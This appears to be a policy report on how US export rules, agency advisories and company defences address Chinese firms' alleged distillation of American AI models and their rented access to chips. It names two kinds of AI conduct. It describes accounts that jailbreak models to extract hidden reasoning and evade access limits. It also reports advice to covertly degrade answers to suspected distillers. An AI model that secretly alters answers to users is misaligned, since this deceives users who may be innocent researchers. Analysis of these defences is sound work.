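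The Commerce Department relied on the military intelligence provision and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It did not use ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations but would have been a poor fit because it did not cover API access.

Much of the legal criticism concerns whether letting a foreigner prompt a model counts as exporting it. Sending the weights themselves abroad clearly does. The department had also used the military intelligence provision, which is tied to particular countries, to require a licence for every foreign person, a step Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. A letter that only required a licence to send weights to China would avoid both problems and be much easier to defend.

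The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of those partners, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

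Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. The withdrawal may leave the court with little to decide.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate, voluntary process in which developers work with the government before they deploy frontier models. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners. That arrangement affects who gets a model early, but it is not an export licence.

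Mayer Brown expects that BIS could eventually write a general control under 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified elsewhere. The November 2026 rule did not include one. Further letters are harder to rule out, because BIS sends them confidentially. The June order became public after Anthropic had to explain why its models had stopped working. A letter that only restricted copies of weights would not interrupt customers' service, so outsiders might never learn of it.

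## What the US government says about Chinese distillation, and how strong the evidence is

The US government's accusations against Chinese AI companies began as complaints from their American competitors. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT's answers, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave new accounts of distillation in February 2026. By September, three federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies by name and called distillation the core of how those companies develop their models.

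### What the American companies disclosed

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees get around its restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid their source. It said the employees had also written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

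Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world and did not name a Chinese company. The report shows that unauthorised distillation is common but provides little evidence of China's part in it.

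The most detailed disclosure came on 23 February, when Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and the model's answer) with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

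In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main skills targeted |
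|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, puts the total at 44.8 million or more, apparently by adding Anthropic's rounded 16 million from February to the 28.8 million from June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to its October 2026 report, cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

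Although the totals are large, average use per account was modest. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt.

Anthropic then linked the accounts to companies, mostly through IP addresses and request metadata (technical details sent with a request). It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

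### From NSTM-4 to the accusation against Moonshot

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum to federal departments, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. A passage of the memo published in Asia Times describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

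In NSTM-4, the government promised to share information with American developers, help them build defences and consider ways to punish those responsible. Kratsios wrote on X that the United States "has evidence" of the campaigns, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. But the public still had little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts, and Just Security described the debate as based on disclosures by the labs that the campaigns had targeted.

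On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Just Security reports that the department also sent Beijing a formal message and that China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless. Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators again in July at meetings in Chengdu, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

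Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July. He wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new open-weight model, Kimi K3, and had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot denied the accusation within days and credited its own innovations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

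The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable was a recent release, Anthropic had switched it off for all customers for eighteen days in June, and K3 was public by 22 July. Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the main training run for a model that size takes a long time. If Moonshot used Fable's answers, it probably did so in the last stages of training.

### The September advisory

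On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies reached the models through several routes, including cloud providers and a grey market of resellers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far.

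The agencies allege only a weak link between the Chinese government and the conduct. They write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered or paid for the conduct. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

The advisory's evidence consists mostly of lists. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies name the American models they say each company distilled and the skills it was after. They do not include account records or sample outputs in these findings, or explain how they connected particular answers to particular Chinese models. Agencies often withhold such details to protect their sources, but without them outsiders have to take the findings largely on trust.

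The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But at least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both, but they do not say so. If they did mean later versions, the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington.

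The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Distilling it would not require a false account.

### Whether the companies broke the rules

The accusations combine three claims: that Chinese companies used accounts in breach of the terms, that they trained models on the answers, and that this training explains why their models are good. A company could have breached the terms without training on the answers, and it could have done both without the training being the reason its models are good.

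The evidence is strongest for misuse of accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic, which run separate services, both reported that DeepSeek had disguised its access. Anthropic says other companies in some cases saw the same actors on their own platforms. The federal agencies reached the same conclusion and named the same companies, although they may have relied partly on what the American developers told them.

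None of the accusers has published the underlying records. The developers also have an interest in the outcome. They compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic, which has long supported export controls on chips, argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. Outside checks are desirable for this reason, though the developers' interests do not make the account data wrong.

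The number of exchanges is less certain than the fact of misuse. Anthropic found that one reseller's network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The SCSP companion also says that using a reseller does not show that a customer is distilling anything. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. That would break Anthropic's regional restrictions, but an engineer asking for help with a bug is not necessarily collecting training data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

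### Whether the answers went into training

An American developer can see the prompts it receives but not what the customer does with the answers. The public evidence that the accused companies trained their main models on those answers is therefore indirect.

Much of the evidence comes from the prompts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. People rarely need this at scale, but it is useful for training a model to reason. The accounts also had Claude grade answers against criteria, so that its scores could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. MiniMax also moved quickly to Anthropic's newest model, as a company seeking the best training data might, although ordinary users switch to new models too.

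Chinese researchers' own publications provide more direct evidence. For its November 2026 story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models in the company's Qwen family. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters's request for comment.

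These papers show that researchers at Alibaba, a leading Chinese company, trained models on answers from American models and said so openly. They do not show that Alibaba's best commercial models depend on such data, or that the researchers used false accounts. A review of published documents also cannot measure what companies do in secret.

Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents by researchers linked to the Chinese military, many collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one, researchers in a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries. Other examples are less relevant to American models. One paper describes using distillation to make an image-processing model small enough to run on drones. Engineers can do this kind of distillation entirely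 with their own models.

While threatening sanctions on 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were "finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, Fedasiuk reports. In the technical sense, a watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text by slightly favouring certain words. Another model trained on enough of that text can pick up the pattern, and a developer who knows what to look for can test for it. A positive result would be good evidence that a company had trained its model on the watermarked model's output.

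Bessent may have been speaking more loosely. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, or use phrases typical of those models. This could come from distillation, but it could also come from training on ordinary web pages, which now contain a lot of chatbot text. As Fedasiuk reports the remark, Bessent did not describe the watermarks or name the models. The agencies did not mention watermarks in their findings on DeepSeek and Moonshot seven weeks later. Without a published test, the remark adds little to the evidence.

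Together, the prompts and the papers make it likely that at least some of the accused companies trained on American models' answers. Moonshot's denial concerns K3. Relative to how specific that accusation is, the government has published less detail about it than about any of its other accusations.

### How much of the progress distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

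There are reasons besides volume to think distillation plays a central role. Expert reasoning is expensive to write by hand, and a developer short of chips can save time and computing power by collecting it from a stronger model. A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction to Reuters as paying for an answer once and using it repeatedly in training. The agencies argue that the $5.6 million training cost DeepSeek quoted for V3 is misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. Companies would also be unlikely to keep replacing banned accounts for months if the answers were of little use.

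But persistence shows only that the answers are valuable, not how much they contribute to a model's quality. The scale of the campaigns is also hard to interpret without knowing how the companies used the data.

If an average answer were 1,000 tokens long, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have produced 13 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the 15.6 trillion tokens in the earlier example of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Even if long coding sessions raised the total tenfold, it would still be below 1%. Distilled answers therefore cannot have supplied most of the text from which such a model learns language and general knowledge.

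The exchanges could still matter a great deal later in training. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that developers can use distilled material at several stages, not only in pre-training, when a model learns from enormous datasets. Later stages need far less data. The Shanghai team used fewer than 11,000 examples, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, under 1% of the February total, could have been enough to teach a model a particular skill. These figures are consistent with Chinese companies doing most of the training themselves and using answers from American models to improve reasoning and coding near the end.

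Sceptics point to inventions that distillation does not explain. Besides DeepSeek's changes to reinforcement learning, Fedasiuk cites Moonshot's work earlier in 2026 on swarms of agents, in which many copies of a model divide up a task, and calls it homegrown. According to Fox Business, Kratsios has also argued that models built on distillation cannot match the originals. His argument is compatible with the agencies' position, since a company can depend on distillation and still remain behind, but it weakens the idea that distillation alone could close the gap.

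Benchmark results do not settle the dispute either. The SCSP companion uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate reading of the chart, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The lead narrowed with R1 soon after the agencies say DeepSeek's campaign began, but it then widened in a year when the agencies say more Chinese companies took up distillation. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains and that benchmark data cannot separate these from the effects of distillation.

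The best test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers, and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies have the data to do this for their own models. Just Security concluded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The September advisory reaches a much stronger conclusion, but its lists of models and skills do not show how central distillation was either. On the public evidence, distillation probably saved Chinese companies time and money and improved particular skills. The phrase "critical core" goes further than the published evidence supports, though the agencies may have classified information that would justify it.

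### No confirmed theft of weights

All these accusations are about companies collecting models' answers through accounts. Neither the developers' disclosures nor the government's findings include a confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. It also said a rival might not bother to break in, because when a company sells a model as a service, a competitor can use ordinary access to try to copy selected abilities.

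The absence of a public case does not show that model weights are safe, because Google can report only what it detected, and a developer whose weights were stolen might not know or might not disclose it.

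## Limiting foreign access to models offered over the internet

Whether trade law can restrict distillation depends on how it treats foreigners' use of models over the internet, and BIS has mostly not regulated that use.

### Why answering a prompt does not export the model

A customer in Shanghai who prompts a California developer's model receives an answer but no copy of the weights, and can no longer use the model once the developer closes the account. Under the usual reading of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the developer has therefore not exported the model.

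BIS worked out this position for cloud computing in an advisory opinion of January 2009. It reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to its customers. It later took a similar view of software that customers use remotely. But an advisory opinion is only the bureau's reading of its own rules, and the bureau can revise that reading.

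The Commerce Department departed from this approach with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order extended even to the company's foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department backed the order with a threat of prosecution. The department never followed the order with a general rule on API use, so the older guidance is still the best indication of how the rules apply to other developers.

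### When an answer is itself controlled

The customer does receive the model's answers, and an answer can itself be subject to the EAR. For example, a foreign customer might ask how to build a gravity meter that BIS controls, and the model might produce unpublished manufacturing details that give the instrument its controlled accuracy. Technology for producing such instruments has its own entry on the Commerce Control List. The EAR define technology by what the information is for, regardless of who or what wrote it, so sending that answer to China could require a licence.

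Few model answers come close to being export-controlled. Models learn largely from public material, which is exempt, and a general explanation of how gravity meters work is not specific enough to be controlled. The hard cases are answers in which a model combines published facts into a design that nobody has published. Employees don't read most answers before they go out, so a developer would have to rely on automated filters to catch these cases.

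It is also unclear who would be the exporter. In the 2009 opinion, BIS reasoned that a company renting out computers does not export the data that customers produce on them. A model developer could make the same argument, but it would be weaker because the developer's own model generates the content.

The model outputs used for distillation are seldom sensitive, because a rival mostly wants good solutions to coding and reasoning problems. Even if BIS treated those solutions as technology for developing an AI model, they would be classified as EAR99, as the weights now are, and most Chinese customers could receive them without a licence.

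### Bans by location and by owner

Companies have therefore set most of the limits themselves. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in June 2024 it told developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting 9 July. Such a block depends on where a connection appears to come from, so it does not stop a Chinese company's office in Singapore from using the API.

Anthropic closed that gap on paper in September 2025, when it barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the customer operates. It argued that governments in those regions can compel companies to share data, and that such companies could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation. Under these terms, a Singaporean start-up with a 60% Chinese parent cannot use Claude, but one with a 40% Chinese shareholder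 passes the ownership test, even if that shareholder has considerable influence.

Both bans go further than the export rules, which generally let an American developer sell API access to an ordinary company in Shanghai. But the bans are contract terms, and the usual penalty for breaking them is a closed account.

The bans have not kept determined buyers out. Anthropic already refused to serve the companies behind the distillation campaigns it reported in February 2026, yet it found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The bans do turn away Chinese-owned businesses that disclose their ownership, most of which have no interest in distillation.

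### Protecting the model's reasoning

By autumn 2026 developers were putting more effort into limiting what a distiller could collect once it had an account. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that this figure covers only "reasoning tokens", the working that a model writes out before it answers.

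Anthropic tested how much a rival could gain from seeing a model's full reasoning. The fullest account of the results is 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, in Chinese. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a student can still learn a lot from the summaries that ordinary customers see.

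Anthropic restricted access to its models' reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the record of a conversation with its newest large models, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

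The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but on a busy service that still affects many people. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a distiller and the classifier catches 90% of those. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 from distillers and up to 999 from legitimate users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that legitimate customers can be charged for a blocked request even though they get no answer. Some developers also had to rewrite software that relied on editing past conversations.

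OpenAI reported similar work in November. In its own test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI measured the success rate of staged attacks, while Anthropic estimated how much real distillers were collecting, so the two results are not directly comparable. Neither company reported a similar fall in the collection of final answers, and Anthropic can count only the distillation that it detects.

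O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Summaries of the reasoning meet part of this need. A developer could also give vetted customers fuller access, although that makes the vetting more important.

### Proposals for legal limits

Requiring identity checks would be the smallest step beyond what companies already do. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested in 2023 that the company dealing directly with a customer should know who that customer is when the use is sensitive. OpenAI began in 2025 to ask some organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. The government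 could require checks under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which BIS used in 2024 to propose that cloud companies identify their foreign customers. That proposal concerned rented computers, so the government would probably need a separate rule for customers who only send prompts. The checks would burden every customer to some degree, because a developer cannot otherwise tell who is foreign.

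A stricter rule would require a licence before a developer served any company with a parent in China or another rival country. The Commerce Department came closest to this with its June order, which applied to all foreigners but bound only one developer. BIS could issue a rule under the Export Control Reform Act using Anthropic's ownership test, but it would have to defend the claim that using a model is an export, or get clearer authority from Congress. That authority might resemble the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill written mainly with rented chips in mind. Developers would have to trace ownership through chains of holding companies, and BIS would have to process applications from businesses even for ordinary uses such as customer service chatbots.

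Neither measure helps much if the developer never deals with the real customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that some aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models through one account, automatically obscure information about their users. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* favours holding such enablers to account. Congress could require resellers and cloud platforms to verify their customers, keep records and pass on warnings. Lawmakers could add these duties to H.R. 8283, the House bill on model theft, which already provides for penalties against networks of fraudulent accounts. Honest intermediaries would have to pay for extra staff and software, and Just Security notes that industry groups have already complained about the bill's burden on cloud companies. Resellers may also be reluctant to give customer lists to a developer that competes with them.

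The most ambitious idea is to treat large-scale querying as a controlled transfer, so that collecting enough answers to train a rival model would need a licence even though each answer on its own would not. H.R. 8283 would make extraction grounds for blacklisting or sanctions, but it would not require a licence for the answers. BIS could try to write such a control under the Export Control Reform Act, but choosing the threshold would be difficult. The Shanghai researchers who trained an Alibaba model on o1's answers needed only about 5,000 of them, and a company running coding agents can easily send more requests than that in normal work. A limit low enough to catch the researchers would therefore require many ordinary customers to get licences, while a limit of several million would miss DeepSeek's alleged campaign of 150,000 exchanges.

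Lawmakers could define the conduct by its purpose instead, but they would then have to say which purposes are wrongful. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) objects that H.R. 8283 defines extraction too broadly because the definition relies on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms, so a developer could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its own. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that the idea of theft has no limit if every breach of terms counts. It considers a trade secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law, but thinks that false identities and other ways of getting around access limits could support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Fedasiuk also wants the government to punish fraud rather than distillation itself. Fraud seems the better target because prosecutors can prove a false identity without knowing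 how the user used the model's answers.

In October 2026 two House members, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, proposed a much lighter measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, would write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. Harrigan worries that rivals are choosing to stay six to twelve months behind American companies and copy their work for 5 to 10% of the cost. Voluntary guidance would put little burden on companies, but it could not compel a careless reseller to act.

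A June text of H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would have a federal director evaluate security measures against model extraction and other threats. H.R. 8283 would also require the government to publish best practices, so Congress may need to decide who writes them.

### What the limits would cost, and whom

Proxy accounts make any rule based on identity hard to enforce, since a distiller willing to break a contract may also be willing to give a compliance officer a false customer identity. Identity checks still help somewhat, because they add time and expense to each replacement account and a verified identity gives investigators someone to question. Restrictions on access to a model's reasoning work better against proxy accounts because they apply to every customer.

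Privacy is harder to protect. Identity checks would give AI companies passports and ownership records to store alongside customers' prompts, which can be very personal. A journalist under a repressive government might stop using the service. Lawmakers could reduce the harm by exempting small users, limiting how long companies keep documents and keeping prompts out of any data they share. But the accounts in Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged only 26 exchanges a day, so an exemption generous enough for an ordinary programmer would also cover those accounts.

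Developers also lose money when they turn distillers away, because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $10 million. Anthropic acknowledges that industry incentives favour doing nothing, which is a reasonable argument for a common legal standard. If every developer must turn the same customers away, the careful ones no longer lose business to the others.

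Restrictions can affect researchers without their knowledge. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it announced that it would limit the model's usefulness for building rival models in ways that users could not see (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said that its blocks on distillation, by contrast, were visible. Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse* (2026) reports that the company apologised within days and promised more openness, but describes the hidden mechanism as a filter against distillation.

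In September the NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, who may then waste money training on poor data. But a university researcher flagged by mistake could publish wrong results, and would have no reason to complain. A visible block with a right of appeal is better for users who might be innocent, although distillers would also learn that the developer has noticed them.

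A distiller that one company shuts out can move to another with weaker protection. Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing its methods and urging other developers and platforms to adopt similar ones. American rules could bring domestic companies up to a common level of protection, but they would have less effect on foreign services and none on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Pushing distillers to a less protected model still has some benefit if that model is also less useful for training others.

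### Whether company defences are enough

The autumn results support an argument against new law. If developers can cut the loss of reasoning by 90% or more within months, they may be able to handle the problem without licences. They can also adjust a classifier in a day, while BIS took eighteen months to delete a rule it had stopped enforcing. Unlike the June order, the developers' defences did not require shutting out every foreigner.

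Just Security, writing before those results, argued that private defences cannot change the incentives of Chinese labs, which gain a great deal from distillation and risk little. A blocked distiller loses an account and some money, and can try again. Anthropic wrote in February that "no company can solve this alone". The defences also protect only the companies that build them.

The autumn results weaken the case for licensing ordinary API customers, which would impose large costs to stop something developers can partly prevent themselves. They do much less to weaken the case for penalising the organisers or helping companies compare what they know.

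### Antitrust and the sharing of account data

A campaign spread across several developers and cloud platforms can look harmless to each of them. The companies could link the activity by exchanging technical indicators, such as payment details or network addresses that recur across suspicious accounts. Anthropic says it already shares indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and some coordination takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting such coordination.

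The worry is understandable because these companies compete for the same customers, and competitors who exchange customer information or agree on whom to refuse can draw antitrust scrutiny. Just Security expects that narrow sharing for security would survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. But that takes case-by-case analysis, and a cautious company lawyer may prefer to share nothing. The three agencies' advice in September to share intelligence across organisations gives companies a good reason to do so, but no legal protection.

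The Law Reform Institute, the Just Security author's organisation, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. There is a precedent for such guidance in 2014, when the two agencies said that antitrust should not be a roadblock to sharing information about cyber threats. Congress wrote that position into law the following year, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

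Just Security proposes the same two steps for AI: guidance first, then a statutory safe harbour, which is a guarantee that companies can share specified security information without breaking antitrust law. Congress could add one to H.R. 8283, whose existing provision covers sharing between companies and the government but not among companies. Competitors could use the exchange to learn about each other's customers or to agree on prices. A safe harbour that covered only indicators of fraud, and excluded prices and ordinary customers' records, would address most of that risk at little public expense.

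## Limiting Chinese companies' rented access to American chips

A company that has collected a model's answers still needs chips to train its own model on them. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent the same chips. For example, a Malaysian company could buy thousands of Nvidia chips, install them in the state of Johor and sell computing time to an AI developer in Beijing. The developer would send its data, train a model and download the weights, while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

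The remote access rule now requires a licence for many shipments of the chips used for such rentals, but not for the rentals themselves. Much of the legal uncertainty about the rule comes from that choice.

### How rented chips escaped the controls

Under BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, a customer who rents a chip in a data centre receives nothing that the EAR control, because the data centre keeps the chip. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Both opinions came years before anyone trained a large language model.

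Renting to Chinese AI developers has since become a large business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, also supplied Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Renting out the chips was generally lawful, but the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed on suspicion that it diverted chips to China, which would have broken the older rules if done without a licence.

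### Earlier attempts to close the gap

BIS first tried to find out who was renting American chips. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and of those customers' ultimate owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted accounts from particular customers or countries.

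The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which does not require an export, and on two presidential orders, one on cyberattacks and one on AI. BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. Even a final version would not have covered an independent Malaysian data centre company, because the duties fell on American providers and their resellers.

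In 2025 Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control a foreigner's remote use of a controlled item as well as its export, reexport or transfer. Like the ENFORCE Act, it would give BIS a power without itself banning anything. Lawler told the House that existing law gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions, ABC News reports. The House passed the bill by a wide bipartisan margin in January 2026, but it has not become law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among pending measures on 4 December.

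In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for China case by case for moderately powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter met certain conditions, including checks that a customer will not give unauthorised users remote access. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance of 31 May on chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, so a Malaysian-owned data centre with Chinese tenants could carry on as before.

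### What section 744.24 requires

The remote access rule adds a new section, 744.24, to the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted customers. The section also applies to computers built around such chips and to associated software and technology. (The text of the rule refers to "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.)

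A customer is restricted if it has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or if its ultimate parent company does. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company but not the Shanghai office of a French company. A start-up with Chinese founders that moved its headquarters to Singapore and has no parent in China would not be restricted either. Anthropic's ownership rule for its API instead adds up shareholdings, so a company with several Chinese investors and no single parent could fall under Anthropic's rule but not BIS's.

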